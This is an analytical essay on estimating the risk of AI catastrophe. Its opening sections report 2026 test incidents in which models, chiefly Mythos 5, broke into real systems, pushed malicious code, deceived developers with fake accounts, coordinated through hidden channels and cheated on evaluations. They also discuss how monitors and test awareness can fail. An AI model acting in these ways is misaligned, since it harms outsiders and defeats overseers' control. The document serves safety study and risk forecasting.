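The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, had a similar incident in late July. Its testers had deliberately allowed internet access, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) points out, so a configuration mistake can't explain this case. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that AISI tested seven models in 122 runs and found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of those runs. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project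 and used fake accounts to pressure its developer, who refused. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) says that no real-world harm resulted but calls the incident serious.

Other companies' models have done similar things. Meta confirmed that one of its models had entered a real company's systems during a test (CNN, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, 2026). Google confirmed that its Gemini model had done the same to three companies (The Indian Express, *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI*, 2026).

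The incident rate in these cases depends heavily on which runs and violations are counted. Three incidents in 141,006 runs is about 1 in 47,000. But Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs, or 21%, which is about 10,000 times as high. The rates differ partly because AISI counted lesser violations as well as break-ins. Anthropic's 141,006 runs also cover several models and include every run in which a model could have reached the internet, whether or not it did. The 21% figure is more relevant for estimating what a model does when it has the opportunity, though it comes from one model and two practice networks.

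### What went wrong, and whether the models hid it

Anthropic at first described its cases as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* quotes a critic's complaint that the company also told Congress the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration", and later retreated from this. Amodei accepted that the company could have handled the matter better.

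By September Anthropic had concluded that the models were at fault too. It identified two failings. One was biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way lets it continue, and the other was recklessness, a willingness to cause harm to finish a task. It found no single cause in the models' training.

The evidence is strongest for Mythos 5. When researchers showed fresh copies of the model each piece of evidence from the incident separately, the copies judged that 79% came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly concluded this about only 1%.

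The researchers also restarted the model from the point where it was about to settle on its plan and added stronger signs that the target was real. The model then acknowledged that the target might be real in 88% of runs, up from about 11%, but it went ahead about 45% of the time either way. Only an unambiguous statement that the target was live on the public internet stopped it from using the original route. Even then, it looked for a simulated way to upload the package in 22% of runs.

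A reminder to attack only the systems named in the task stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of runs when it came immediately before the model's next action, but in 40% when the model had taken three more steps since the reminder. This suggests that an instruction given at the start of a task lasting many hours may have little effect by the end. The incidents lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

Anthropic found that the models in its four cases never tried to hide evidence of their actions. But Mythos 5 was somewhat less open when it expected its operators to read its answers. It acknowledged possible harm in 13% of its answers to ordinary questions, and in 27% when researchers said the answer would stay private.

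The UK case did involve deception. According to iTnews, Mythos 5 created a second account posing as an independent reviewer to vouch for its code. When another user called the code malicious, the model denied wrongdoing and replaced it with another malicious version, which it claimed fixed an accidental mistake. The model deceived strangers rather than the people running the test, but the case still shows that it can conceal its actions, even though it did not do so in Anthropic's four cases.

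AISI's researchers later repeated the situation in simulations. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that the model often attacked even when it said, if asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The problem was most pronounced in Mythos 5, but they found similar results in other companies' models, so it is probably not peculiar to one developer's training.

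### Which features of a catastrophe were present

The table compares the 2026 cases with what a catastrophe through loss of control would probably involve.

| Feature | In the 2026 cases |
|---|---|
| Going beyond permitted limits | Present |
| Harm to outsiders | Present but small, with no deaths |
| Deceiving people | Present in the UK case |
| Cooperation between AI agents | Present in one UK run and at OpenAI |
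| Getting around human controls | Partly present at OpenAI |
| Goals beyond the assigned task | Anthropic found none in its four cases |
| Continuing after people try to stop it | Absent in the UK case |

In one UK test run, Mythos 5 published its account details for other agents taking the same test to use, and left instructions for working together. Eastern Eye's *UK AI Security Institute Exposes the Most Dangerous Behaviours* describes agents at OpenAI leaving one another messages in an internal database. When researchers removed that channel, the agents reportedly found another, and one of them later tried to hack another company.

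People could still stop the models. AISI ended its tests and isolated the affected machines within about an hour of a security alert, and the operators of the software library removed Mythos 5's package within an hour. In some of Anthropic's cases, the models themselves tried to stop the task.

AI's own record can therefore replace analogy on some questions. An analogy with chimpanzees is no longer needed to show that an AI system can exceed its instructions, disregard signs that it is harming people, or deceive them. Analogy is still needed on whether an AI system would keep power once people tried to take it back, because no recorded system has been in a position to do so. Because the last two features were missing, the chance of any of these break-ins ending in catastrophe was probably tiny, but nobody has data from which to estimate it.

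The test conditions also limit what we can infer from these actions. The models had instructions to hack something and lacked their usual safeguards, and Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. It also found that its newer live monitors would reliably have blocked the actions.

A separate monitor that reads a model's written reasoning afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's mistaken reasoning that nothing real was at stake. The mistake that led the model to continue would also have made the monitor fail. Shared causes like this make nuclear safety calculations too optimistic.

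### Misbehaviour rates in tests

Developers also test for misbehaviour by putting a model through many prepared situations and counting how often it breaks the rules. Anthropic tested several models in a sandbox, a closed environment, after removing some of its barriers. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Opus 5.5 in 3.3% and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1% (Help Net Security, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, 2026).

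Anthropic had also built a simulation of the break-ins in which the only solution was outside the permitted systems. The table shows the results alongside those from AISI's live test.

| Test | What counted | Mythos 5 | Newer Claude models |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's live test | Any unsanctioned action | 21% | Not tested |
| Simulated break-in | A severely harmful action | About 80% | About 30% (Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1) |
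| Weakened sandbox | Using outside credentials or files | 39% | 3.3% (Opus 5.5), 3.1% (Mythos 5.2) |

Mythos 5 misbehaved in 21% to 80% of runs, depending on the test. Researchers chose situations likely to elicit misbehavior, so these rates don't show how often the model misbehaves in ordinary use. They are most useful for comparing models on the same test, and that comparison shows a large improvement.

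Some of that improvement could come from training on situations that resemble the tests. Anthropic found that more training on good behaviour reduced biased reasoning on a test it had kept separate, which suggests that at least part of the improvement is general. It also admits that its pre-release checks had not revealed misbehaviour as severe as the break-ins, because it had never tested that combination of circumstances.

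Wider use could still offset the gain. The improvement from 39% to 3.1% would cancel out if the number of opportunities grew about thirteenfold.

AISI has run a broader test of cheating, which it defines as breaking a rule or going outside the bounds of a task as a shortcut to the goal. It ran five leading models 475 times each, and all five cheated, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). Their methods included looking up answers online, getting around network restrictions and attacking systems unrelated to the task. When asked afterwards, the models both identified what they had done and called it wrong less than half the time.

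More capable models did not cheat more often. AISI thinks this is because cheating depends more on how developers train a model than on its ability. If so, progress in AI need not bring more misbehaviour, but a moderate trend could easily go unnoticed in a sample of five models. AISI also warns that more capable models may find new ways to cheat or try harder to conceal it.

### Models that suspect a test

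All these rates assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as elsewhere. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. In one of its tests, a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as intended. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) say that some of these properties are weakening faster than they had expected.

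A model can consider that a situation might be a test without acting differently because of it. Anthropic tried to measure how often the model does act differently by examining its internal workings for signs that it treated a situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, reports that this happened in 43% of Mythos 5.2's behavioural audits, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1, but criticises Anthropic for saying little about how, or how much, the model's behaviour changed.

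A low measured rate of misbehavior is compatible with both a modest problem and a severe one, because a model may behave better when it suspects a test. Suppose a model never misbehaves when it suspects a test, and misbehaves at a rate q when it doesn't. If it suspects a test in a share s of scenarios, the measured rate is (1 − s) × q. With a measured rate of 3.1%, q is 5.4% if s is 43%, and 78% if s is 96%. These inputs come from different tests, and the assumption is a worst case, so neither result is an estimate for Mythos 5.2.

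The 30% figure could also be too high. In Anthropic's simulated break-in, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated, and they might have held back in a real situation. But Mythos 5 also said its surroundings were simulated when they were real. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating misbehaviour in tests as important evidence even when a model says it thinks nothing is real. This is sensible because a model that wrongly concludes it is in a simulation can do as much damage as one that doesn't care.

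Redwood Research, an AI safety group, argues that assessments of how models behave are less reliable than developers claim. It thinks tests for hidden abilities are weak because models probably recognise the tests and could deliberately underperform. It notes that outside evaluators also rely on such assessments, as METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, does in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, though METR expresses more doubt about them than developers do.

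### Low risk because of limited ability

The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that in August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models in high-stakes settings to "low", from "very low" in February.

METR examined the new estimate in its October *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). Its best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited rather than because of their safeguards or training. METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version also made METR think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public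 evidence suggested.

If AI models could not have caused a catastrophe by now, whatever their aims, then we would expect none so far whether those aims were safe or dangerous, and the absence of one is not evidence for either. The break-ins are more informative, because a model that stayed within its limits would have produced fewer of them.

Limited ability is also a reason for safety that disappears as AI improves. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) had already relied on it in part for the much weaker Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. In a later study, METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*. METR thinks AI's help with the research explains much of the acceleration.

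METR cautions that the faster progress may apply only to well-specified tasks, which a computer can grade, and not to the messier work that taking control would require. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi tentatively agrees that the risk from Anthropic's November model remains low. But a rating based on what a model can't do applies only to that model, so evaluators have to establish it again for each more capable model.

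## Combining the analogies into a probability

Most of the cases so far give either a separate figure or none. Freitas-Groff combined his reference classes into one starting estimate for extinction and another for the share of humanity's resources that AGI would control.

### From many base rates to one

Within each class, he took a weighted average of the base rates he could find. The weights were equal by default, but he reduced them for rates that measured nearly the same thing, and occasionally changed one because he thought a comparison was unusually good or bad. He then averaged the classes, giving most weight to the arrival of intelligent species, the next most to other extinction threats, and far less to the rest.

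He calculated the arithmetic mean of the probabilities and the geometric mean of their odds, p/(1 − p). The geometric mean of n figures is the nth root of their product. Using odds instead of probabilities makes little difference when the probabilities are small. A single zero would make the geometric mean zero regardless of the other figures, so he replaced zeros with the next lowest figure.

| Period | Extinction, arithmetic | Extinction, geometric | Share of resources, arithmetic | Share of resources, geometric |
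|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten years | 1.0% | 0.007% | 14% | 0.8% |
| Fifty years | 3.75% | 0.03% | 16% | 26% |
| No time limit | 5.0% | 0.13% | 33% | 3.3% |

His range for the probability of extinction by 2070 runs from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. It is wider than the gap between the two fifty-year averages because it also covers other ways of interpreting and combining the classes. It isn't a confidence interval, and the true risk could lie outside it.

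The 26% figure is probably a mistake, because AGI could hardly control 26% of resources within fifty years if its eventual share were 3.3%. The arithmetic figures rise steadily with time, so 16% is the better one to quote.

Even so, the expected share of resources is several times the chance of extinction. That fits the history it's based on, in which newcomers often took land or wealth from others but much less often wiped them out. The 16% isn't a probability of harm, though. When asked how much of it would mean a loss of human autonomy, Freitas-Groff guessed that AI would erode autonomy over about 10% of the future, an estimate he called rough and nebulous.

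### Three classes, two averages

A smaller example shows how much the choice of average affects the estimate. The class averages over fifty years are about 0.005% for known extinction threats, 6.7% for new species and 3.9% for inventions. With equal weights, their arithmetic mean is about 3.5% and their geometric mean about 0.5%.

| | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 3.5% | 0.5% |
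| Weights of 50% for species, 30% for threats, 20% for inventions | 4.1% | 0.7% |
| Equal weights, threats ten times lower | 3.5% | 0.2% |
| Equal weights, threats left out | 5.3% | 5.1% |

The weights matter less here than the type of average. High figures dominate the arithmetic mean, so it barely changes if the lowest class is 0.0005% instead of 0.005%. The geometric mean is very sensitive to low figures, and including the extinction threats reduces it by a factor of ten.

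The arithmetic mean is right for someone who thinks one of the three classes describes AGI but has no idea which. Each class's figure (6.7%, 3.9%, and so on) then has a one in three chance of being the risk, so the total probability is their ordinary average. The geometric mean suits someone who thinks all three figures are rough measurements of the same quantity, each as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low.

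### The dispute over "Dissolving AI Risk"

In 2022 the health economist Alex Bates made this choice explicit in his essay "Dissolving AI Risk". Bates started from Carlsmith's model, in which an AI catastrophe requires six steps, each with its own probability given that the earlier steps occur. He asked 42 people interested in AI risk to estimate the probability of each step. He then picked one person's answer at random for each step, multiplied the six answers, and repeated this 5,000 times.

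The results had an arithmetic mean of nearly 10% but a geometric mean of 1.6%, and just over half were below 3%. Bates concluded that we probably live in a world where the risk is low. A single low answer makes the product low, and a high answer elsewhere can't offset it because no probability exceeds 100%.

*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*, which describes an interactive version of the same model, argues that this apparent fall in risk is an illusion. Suppose a catastrophe needs two steps, and the probability of each is independently either 10% or 90%, with even odds. The four possible products are 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. Their median and geometric mean are both 9%, but their arithmetic mean is 25%, the same as if each step had a probability of 50%. Over many such cases, a catastrophe would happen a quarter of the time, so 25% is the right figure for a bet.

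Describing the same kind of problem the other way round reverses the illusion. If people survive only when two safeguards both work, and each is equally likely to have a 10% or a 90% chance of working, the median chance of survival is 9%. Uncertainty now seems to make catastrophe more likely, but the average chance of catastrophe is still 75%, the same as if each safeguard had a 50% chance of working.

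Bates took the method from a paper on why we see no alien civilisations, which estimated the probability that there are none. The effect is real in that case, because spreading out the estimates makes very low numbers more likely. Estimating the probability of a catastrophe requires the mean instead.

The essay argues more convincingly that if the risk is either 1% or 81%, it is worth spending a lot to find out which, and that a plan designed for 25% might suit neither. Bates also had some evidence for his view of averages, since the geometric mean of odds beat the arithmetic mean in two large tests of pooling people's forecasts. But even a leading advocate of the geometric mean recommends the arithmetic mean for combining models with mutually exclusive assumptions.

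Reference classes are more like rival models than like a panel of forecasters, so 3.5% summarizes the three better than 0.5% does. That figure still depends on how well the weights are chosen. A reader who thinks none of the classes resembles AGI would need to add a fourth possibility, "something else", which has no base rate.

Bates's method also mixed different people's answers, which hid the fact that those who were pessimistic about one step tended to be pessimistic about others. No choice of average can fix this. When he instead multiplied each person's own six answers, the arithmetic mean rose from nearly 10% to about 17%.

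### Updating on evidence about AI itself

A base rate is a place to start, and Freitas-Groff suggests adjusting it by asking what odds ratio each further argument implies. The rule is:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if a catastrophe is coming, divided by its probability otherwise. A 3.5% probability is odds of 0.036 to 1. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 raises the odds to 0.109 to 1, a probability of about 10%.

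| Starting estimate | Evidence three times likelier if no catastrophe is coming | Evidence three times likelier if one is | Evidence ten times likelier if one is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5% | 1.2% | 10% | 27% |
| 0.5% | 0.2% | 1.5% | 4.8% |

Alarming evidence can have a modest likelihood ratio. Someone might put the chance of events like the 2026 break-ins at 90% in a world heading for catastrophe and 60% in a world that will be fine, because careless testing and software that pushes hard to complete its tasks would be common in both. The ratio is then 1.5, which raises a 3.5% probability of catastrophe to 5.2%.

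It is also easy to count the same evidence twice. Two independent findings, each with a likelihood ratio of 3, would raise a probability of 3.5% to about 10% and then to 25%. But if the second finding is another result of whatever caused the first, the probability stays at 10%. Anyone who gave the species class extra weight because AGI would be highly intelligent has already used that fact and can't use it again to update the probability.

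Some evidence bears on which class fits AGI, and so affects the risk estimate only indirectly. For example, AI systems might behave in a way that is three times as likely if AGI resembles a new species as if it resembles either of the others. The species class's weight would then rise from one-third to three-fifths, and the arithmetic mean from 3.5% to 4.8%. Changing the weights alone cannot raise the estimate above 6.7%, the highest of the three classes' estimates, so a higher figure requires an argument about AI that none of the classes contains.

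### Whether there is anything to average

Narayanan and Kapoor would reject the first step of the calculation. They say in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that a forecaster can persuade a sceptic with past frequencies, a well-tested theory, or a record of good judgement, and that none of these is available for extinction from AI.

Past frequencies are good enough for estimating risk in car insurance, where the choice of reference class might change an estimate by 20%. The paper finds nothing comparable in animal extinctions, the Industrial Revolution or accidents with mass deaths, because none of these shows whether people will build superintelligence or lose control of it. Theory works for asteroids, because astronomers can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts and calculate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky and ruin harvests.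 Nobody has such a theory for technological progress and politics. That leaves personal judgement, which the paper describes as "feelings dressed up as numbers".

The most original argument is about track records. Suppose one forecaster always knows the true probability, and another is just as good but never gives a probability below 1%. If they answer different sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100%, it would take about 100 million forecasts for the usual logarithmic scoring rule to reliably rank the first forecaster higher. With the Brier score, another common rule, it would take about a trillion. A forecaster could therefore have an excellent record and still overestimate every risk below 1%.

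Narayanan and Kapoor are right about ordinary track records, but they go too far in calling such exaggeration undetectable. The 100 million figure comes largely from comparing forecasters on different questions, nearly all about events that aren't rare. If both forecasters answered the same questions, about 100,000 would be enough, or about 1,000 if every question concerned an event with a true probability below 1%. Someone who gives 1% to things that almost never happen is even easier to catch, since 300 independent forecasts of 1% with no event would be hard to explain if 1% were right. The harder problem is that a good record on rare floods or bankruptcies might not carry over to AI.

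They also suspect that published estimates are too high. People who think AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people worried about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting it. The logarithmic scoring rule gives an infinite penalty to anyone who assigns zero to something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has reason to err upwards. They acknowledge that there are also reasons why estimates might be too low, but leave these out because they think the burden of proof lies with those who want to restrict AI development. That may be a fair rule for policy, but it doesn't help to estimate the risk.

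### Degrees of uniqueness

Every event is unique in some respects, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves call the lack of a reference class "a matter of degree, not kind". They quote the psychologist and forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock on whether Greece would leave the euro. No country had ever left, but forecasters could still look at failed negotiations, withdrawals from treaties or forced changes of currency. Narayanan and Kapoor think AI extinction is much further from any precedent than a Greek exit was. They are probably right, which is a good reason to give a wide range of probabilities but not obviously a reason to give none.

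Trading rival reference classes, or "reference-class tennis," can also become a way to avoid an argument. Yudkowsky has complained that people invoke the "outside view" to end the conversation, as if their own class settled the matter and all further reasoning about AI were bias. Freitas-Groff instead uses the classes as a starting point for discussion.

Sceptics also cite failed prophecies of doom, but this class needs particular care. It raises the dispute over survivorship bias again, and some of the warnings may have helped to prevent what they warned of. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* describes a "sleepwalk bias", in which forecasters underestimate how hard other people will try to avoid a disaster. Someone warns that a disaster will happen unless people act, others hear a flat prediction, and people then act. This is a good reason to discount forecasts that assume nobody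 responds, but it is less reassuring about a danger that leaves little time to respond.

### Decisions without an agreed number

A government that refuses to estimate the risk still has to decide how much to spend on reducing it. Suppose it would pay $100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's economic output, to avert certain extinction, and a safety programme would cut the probability of extinction by a tenth. The programme is then worth its cost if that probability is above a threshold that depends only on the programme's price.

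| Cost of the programme | Worth it if the probability exceeds | At 0.5% | At 3.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 0.01% | Yes | Yes |
| $200 billion | 2% | No | Yes |
| $1 trillion | 10% | No | No |

Rejecting the $1 billion programme means betting that the probability is below 1 in 10,000, the bottom of Freitas-Groff's range, or that the programme wouldn't work. A rough range is enough to decide whether to fund the cheapest and most expensive programmes, and the choice of average matters only for the one in between.

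Narayanan and Kapoor have two good replies. If extinction counts as the loss of everyone who might ever live, almost any probability justifies almost any sacrifice, so the estimate no longer helps anyone choose a policy. And in a democracy, officials who restrict what people may do owe them an explanation, which "forecasters said 3%" doesn't provide. They recommend policies that would help even if the risk is negligible. One reader answered that, because the risk is uncertain, policies should also hold up if it is high, and asked how Narayanan and Kapoor could be so confident that restricting AI would probably increase the danger. That seems a fair question for anyone who thinks the risk can't be estimated.

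A range also excludes some positions, if its reference classes are relevant at all. Freitas-Groff concludes that most of his reference classes do not support a better-than-even chance of doom, but that worry about AGI doesn't depend on a vanishingly small probability either. Someone who puts the probability at 90% or one in a billion can still be right, but needs reasons specific to AI that are strong enough to justify an estimate so far outside the range. Going from 3.5% to 90% takes a likelihood ratio of about 250.

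### "AI is different"

Many people would supply that ratio by saying that AI is different from everything in the record. One objection, published in 2026, is that this premise shields the case for AI catastrophe from history. Whenever a base rate looks reassuring, someone imagines a future system powerful enough to make the comparison fail. If a sceptic mentions a bottleneck, such as slow experiments, the reply is that enough intelligence will get round it. Because nobody has specified the system in detail, people can assume it differs from any precedent in whatever way would defeat the comparison. No observation of present AI counts against the premise, since it concerns something that doesn't exist yet.

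Another part of the argument is that historians with full archives still disagree about what ended slavery, and economists still disagree about how much the internet added to growth. If we can't explain the past with all the facts available, we should expect to do worse at deducing the future from a definition of intelligence.

One reply was that we sometimes have only conceptual arguments. Televisions and telephones didn't automate most intellectual work, but that is only weak evidence about whether AI will, because AI has a clear mechanism for doing so, which they lacked.

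"AI is different" is a fair objection if the person making it explains what the difference is and what follows from it. For example, companies might be a poor guide to AI because AI systems can copy themselves and need no human staff, and this objection would be weaker if AI systems kept depending on people. Simply claiming that a superintelligence would find a way gives no prediction that anyone could check beforehand. Sceptics also rely on the premise that AI is different. Narayanan and Kapoor dismiss alarming reference classes because AI extinction is unlike any past event. Anyone who rejects one side's historical analogies on this ground can't consistently keep the other side's.

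### What forecasters did with base rates

The largest attempt to collect careful numerical forecasts was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, its 169 participants included experts on various threats and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate short-term predictions. They made forecasts, then discussed them in teams and tried to change one another's minds.

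The median AI expert gave a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. The middle half of the experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%, while three-quarters of the superforecasters gave 1% or less. Months of discussion changed few minds, even though participants could earn money for persuading others.

Superforecasters did use base rates, but often ones absent from Freitas-Groff's list, drawn from past enthusiasm about AI rather than past catastrophes. Comments quoted in *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* mention earlier periods of fast AI progress that petered out and decades of wrong predictions about AGI.

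That class led them to poor forecasts over the next few years. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares forecasts with language models' results on three tests, which covered mathematics, general knowledge and reading long texts. Superforecasters had assigned probabilities of 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1% to the results that occurred, while the experts had assigned 21.4%, 25% and 43.5%, two to three and a half times as high.

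*Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate over all 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025, so their records don't show that the experts' 3% is the better estimate. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. The three results also probably share a cause, so they amount to less than three separate pieces of evidence. They weaken one argument for a low figure, that AI would stall as it had before, but they don't show whether people would keep control of a system that didn't stall.

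The composition of the groups may explain part of the gap. About 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which is much concerned with AI risk, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Wording also strongly affects the answers of people without training. When the organisers asked members of the public about extinction, the median answer was 5% with one phrasing of the question and about 1 in 15 million with another.

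For the later study *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2024) brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI and examined why they disagreed. The worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. The gap is far wider than the one between the tournament's medians because the organisers had picked people for their disagreement.

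The newest comparable survey, from May and June 2026, asked about a much smaller disaster. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, the median expert gave a 62% chance, and the median superforecaster 70%, that by the end of 2050 an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or do $100 billion of damage. At least at this threshold, the superforecasters are no longer the less worried group. This doesn't show that they have raised their estimate of extinction, which would take 160 million times as many deaths.

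### Ten ways to estimate an existential risk

Reference classes and forecasters are only two of the options. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) rated ten methods on four criteria in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*. The table shows seven of the methods.

| Method | Rigour | Handling of uncertainty | Ease of use | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
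| Extrapolation from past data | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Bayesian networks | High to medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Adapting large scientific models | High | High | Very low | High |
| One person's opinion | Low to medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Surveys of experts | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Structured discussion among experts | High to medium | Medium | Low | Medium |

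No method is best on every criterion. Freitas-Groff's exercise belongs mostly in the top row, where methods are easy to use but score low on everything else. Even researchers who use past data can disagree. Two groups used the same simple model to estimate the chance that flu research would start a pandemic, and their answers differed by a factor of more than ten million.

Large scientific models score best, but they exist for the climate and asteroids, not for AGI. Bayesian networks are diagrams in which the probability of each event depends on the events that lead to it, so unlike a simple fault tree, they can represent shared causes. Someone still has to supply the probabilities, and where evidence is thin, the starting guesses largely determine the result.

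All the AI estimates that Beard and colleagues found relied at least partly on personal opinion. They would like more structured discussion, such as the Delphi technique, in which experts answer anonymously, read a summary of everyone's reasons and then revise their answers. The 2022 tournament did much of what they had asked for. It made participants' reasons public, but participants disagreed almost as much at the end as at the start. That is useful to know, although the Delphi technique is meant to bring experts closer to agreement.

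In his reply, which the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe* summarises, Seth Baum points out that the methods rated as giving better results are harder to use. He also separates the probability that an event happens from the probability that it is severe enough to count, much as the near-miss estimates of nuclear war do.

Baum doubts that a probability estimate is always worth having. If a measure reduces a risk and has no downside, people should take it whatever the probability, and decision-makers often learn more from the analysis than from its final figure. This argument holds for safeguards that are easy to adopt, but it is less helpful for burdensome ones, such as a long delay in AI development, where people mostly disagree about the size of the risk.

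In *Existential Risk Assessment*, Beard, Rowe and Fox accept that rigour trades off against ease of use but say researchers could easily improve on both. Many had skipped steps that took almost no effort, such as writing down their reasoning and how unsure they were.

### Asking insurers to price invented disasters

All these methods start from a disaster that somebody has already thought of. In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) think the greater difficulty with AI is that nobody has thought of many of the possible disasters. They also warn against assuming that the worst event on record is the worst possible.

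One proposal is for an agency to write a detailed story of an AI catastrophe, including the people, systems and actions involved at each stage. Insurance underwriters, who set prices for risks, then estimate how likely the catastrophe is within a given period and how much it would cost. The agency combines their estimates with evidence from real events, publishes the result and writes another story. Over time, disasters move from the unimagined category to the imagined one, so the estimate of total risk covers more of what could go wrong. The underwriters make the estimates because people who have just invented a vivid story may find it too convincing.

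The precedent comes from terrorism insurance, where a US government programme asked insurers to estimate their losses if a car bomb spread 15,000 curies of radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta on a particular morning. No such attack had ever happened, but insurers knew which buildings and workers they covered nearby.

However, the Atlanta exercise was mainly about estimating losses, which insurers are well placed to do. They have no similar advantage in judging how likely an AI system is to seize control of a power grid. Combining the probabilities of different scenarios is also hard. Twenty scenarios with a 0.05% chance each add up to 1% if no two can happen together, and less if they overlap. The total also leaves out any scenario nobody has thought of.

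Insurance pricing should work best for disasters that leave the economy functioning, such as an AI-assisted attack on hospitals or a failure that shuts down ports. An insurer that underprices one of these will lose money and learn from it. Extinction would provide no such correction, because nobody would be left to file a claim. Prediction markets, in which people bet on events, have the same weakness because a trader who correctly bet on human extinction could never collect.
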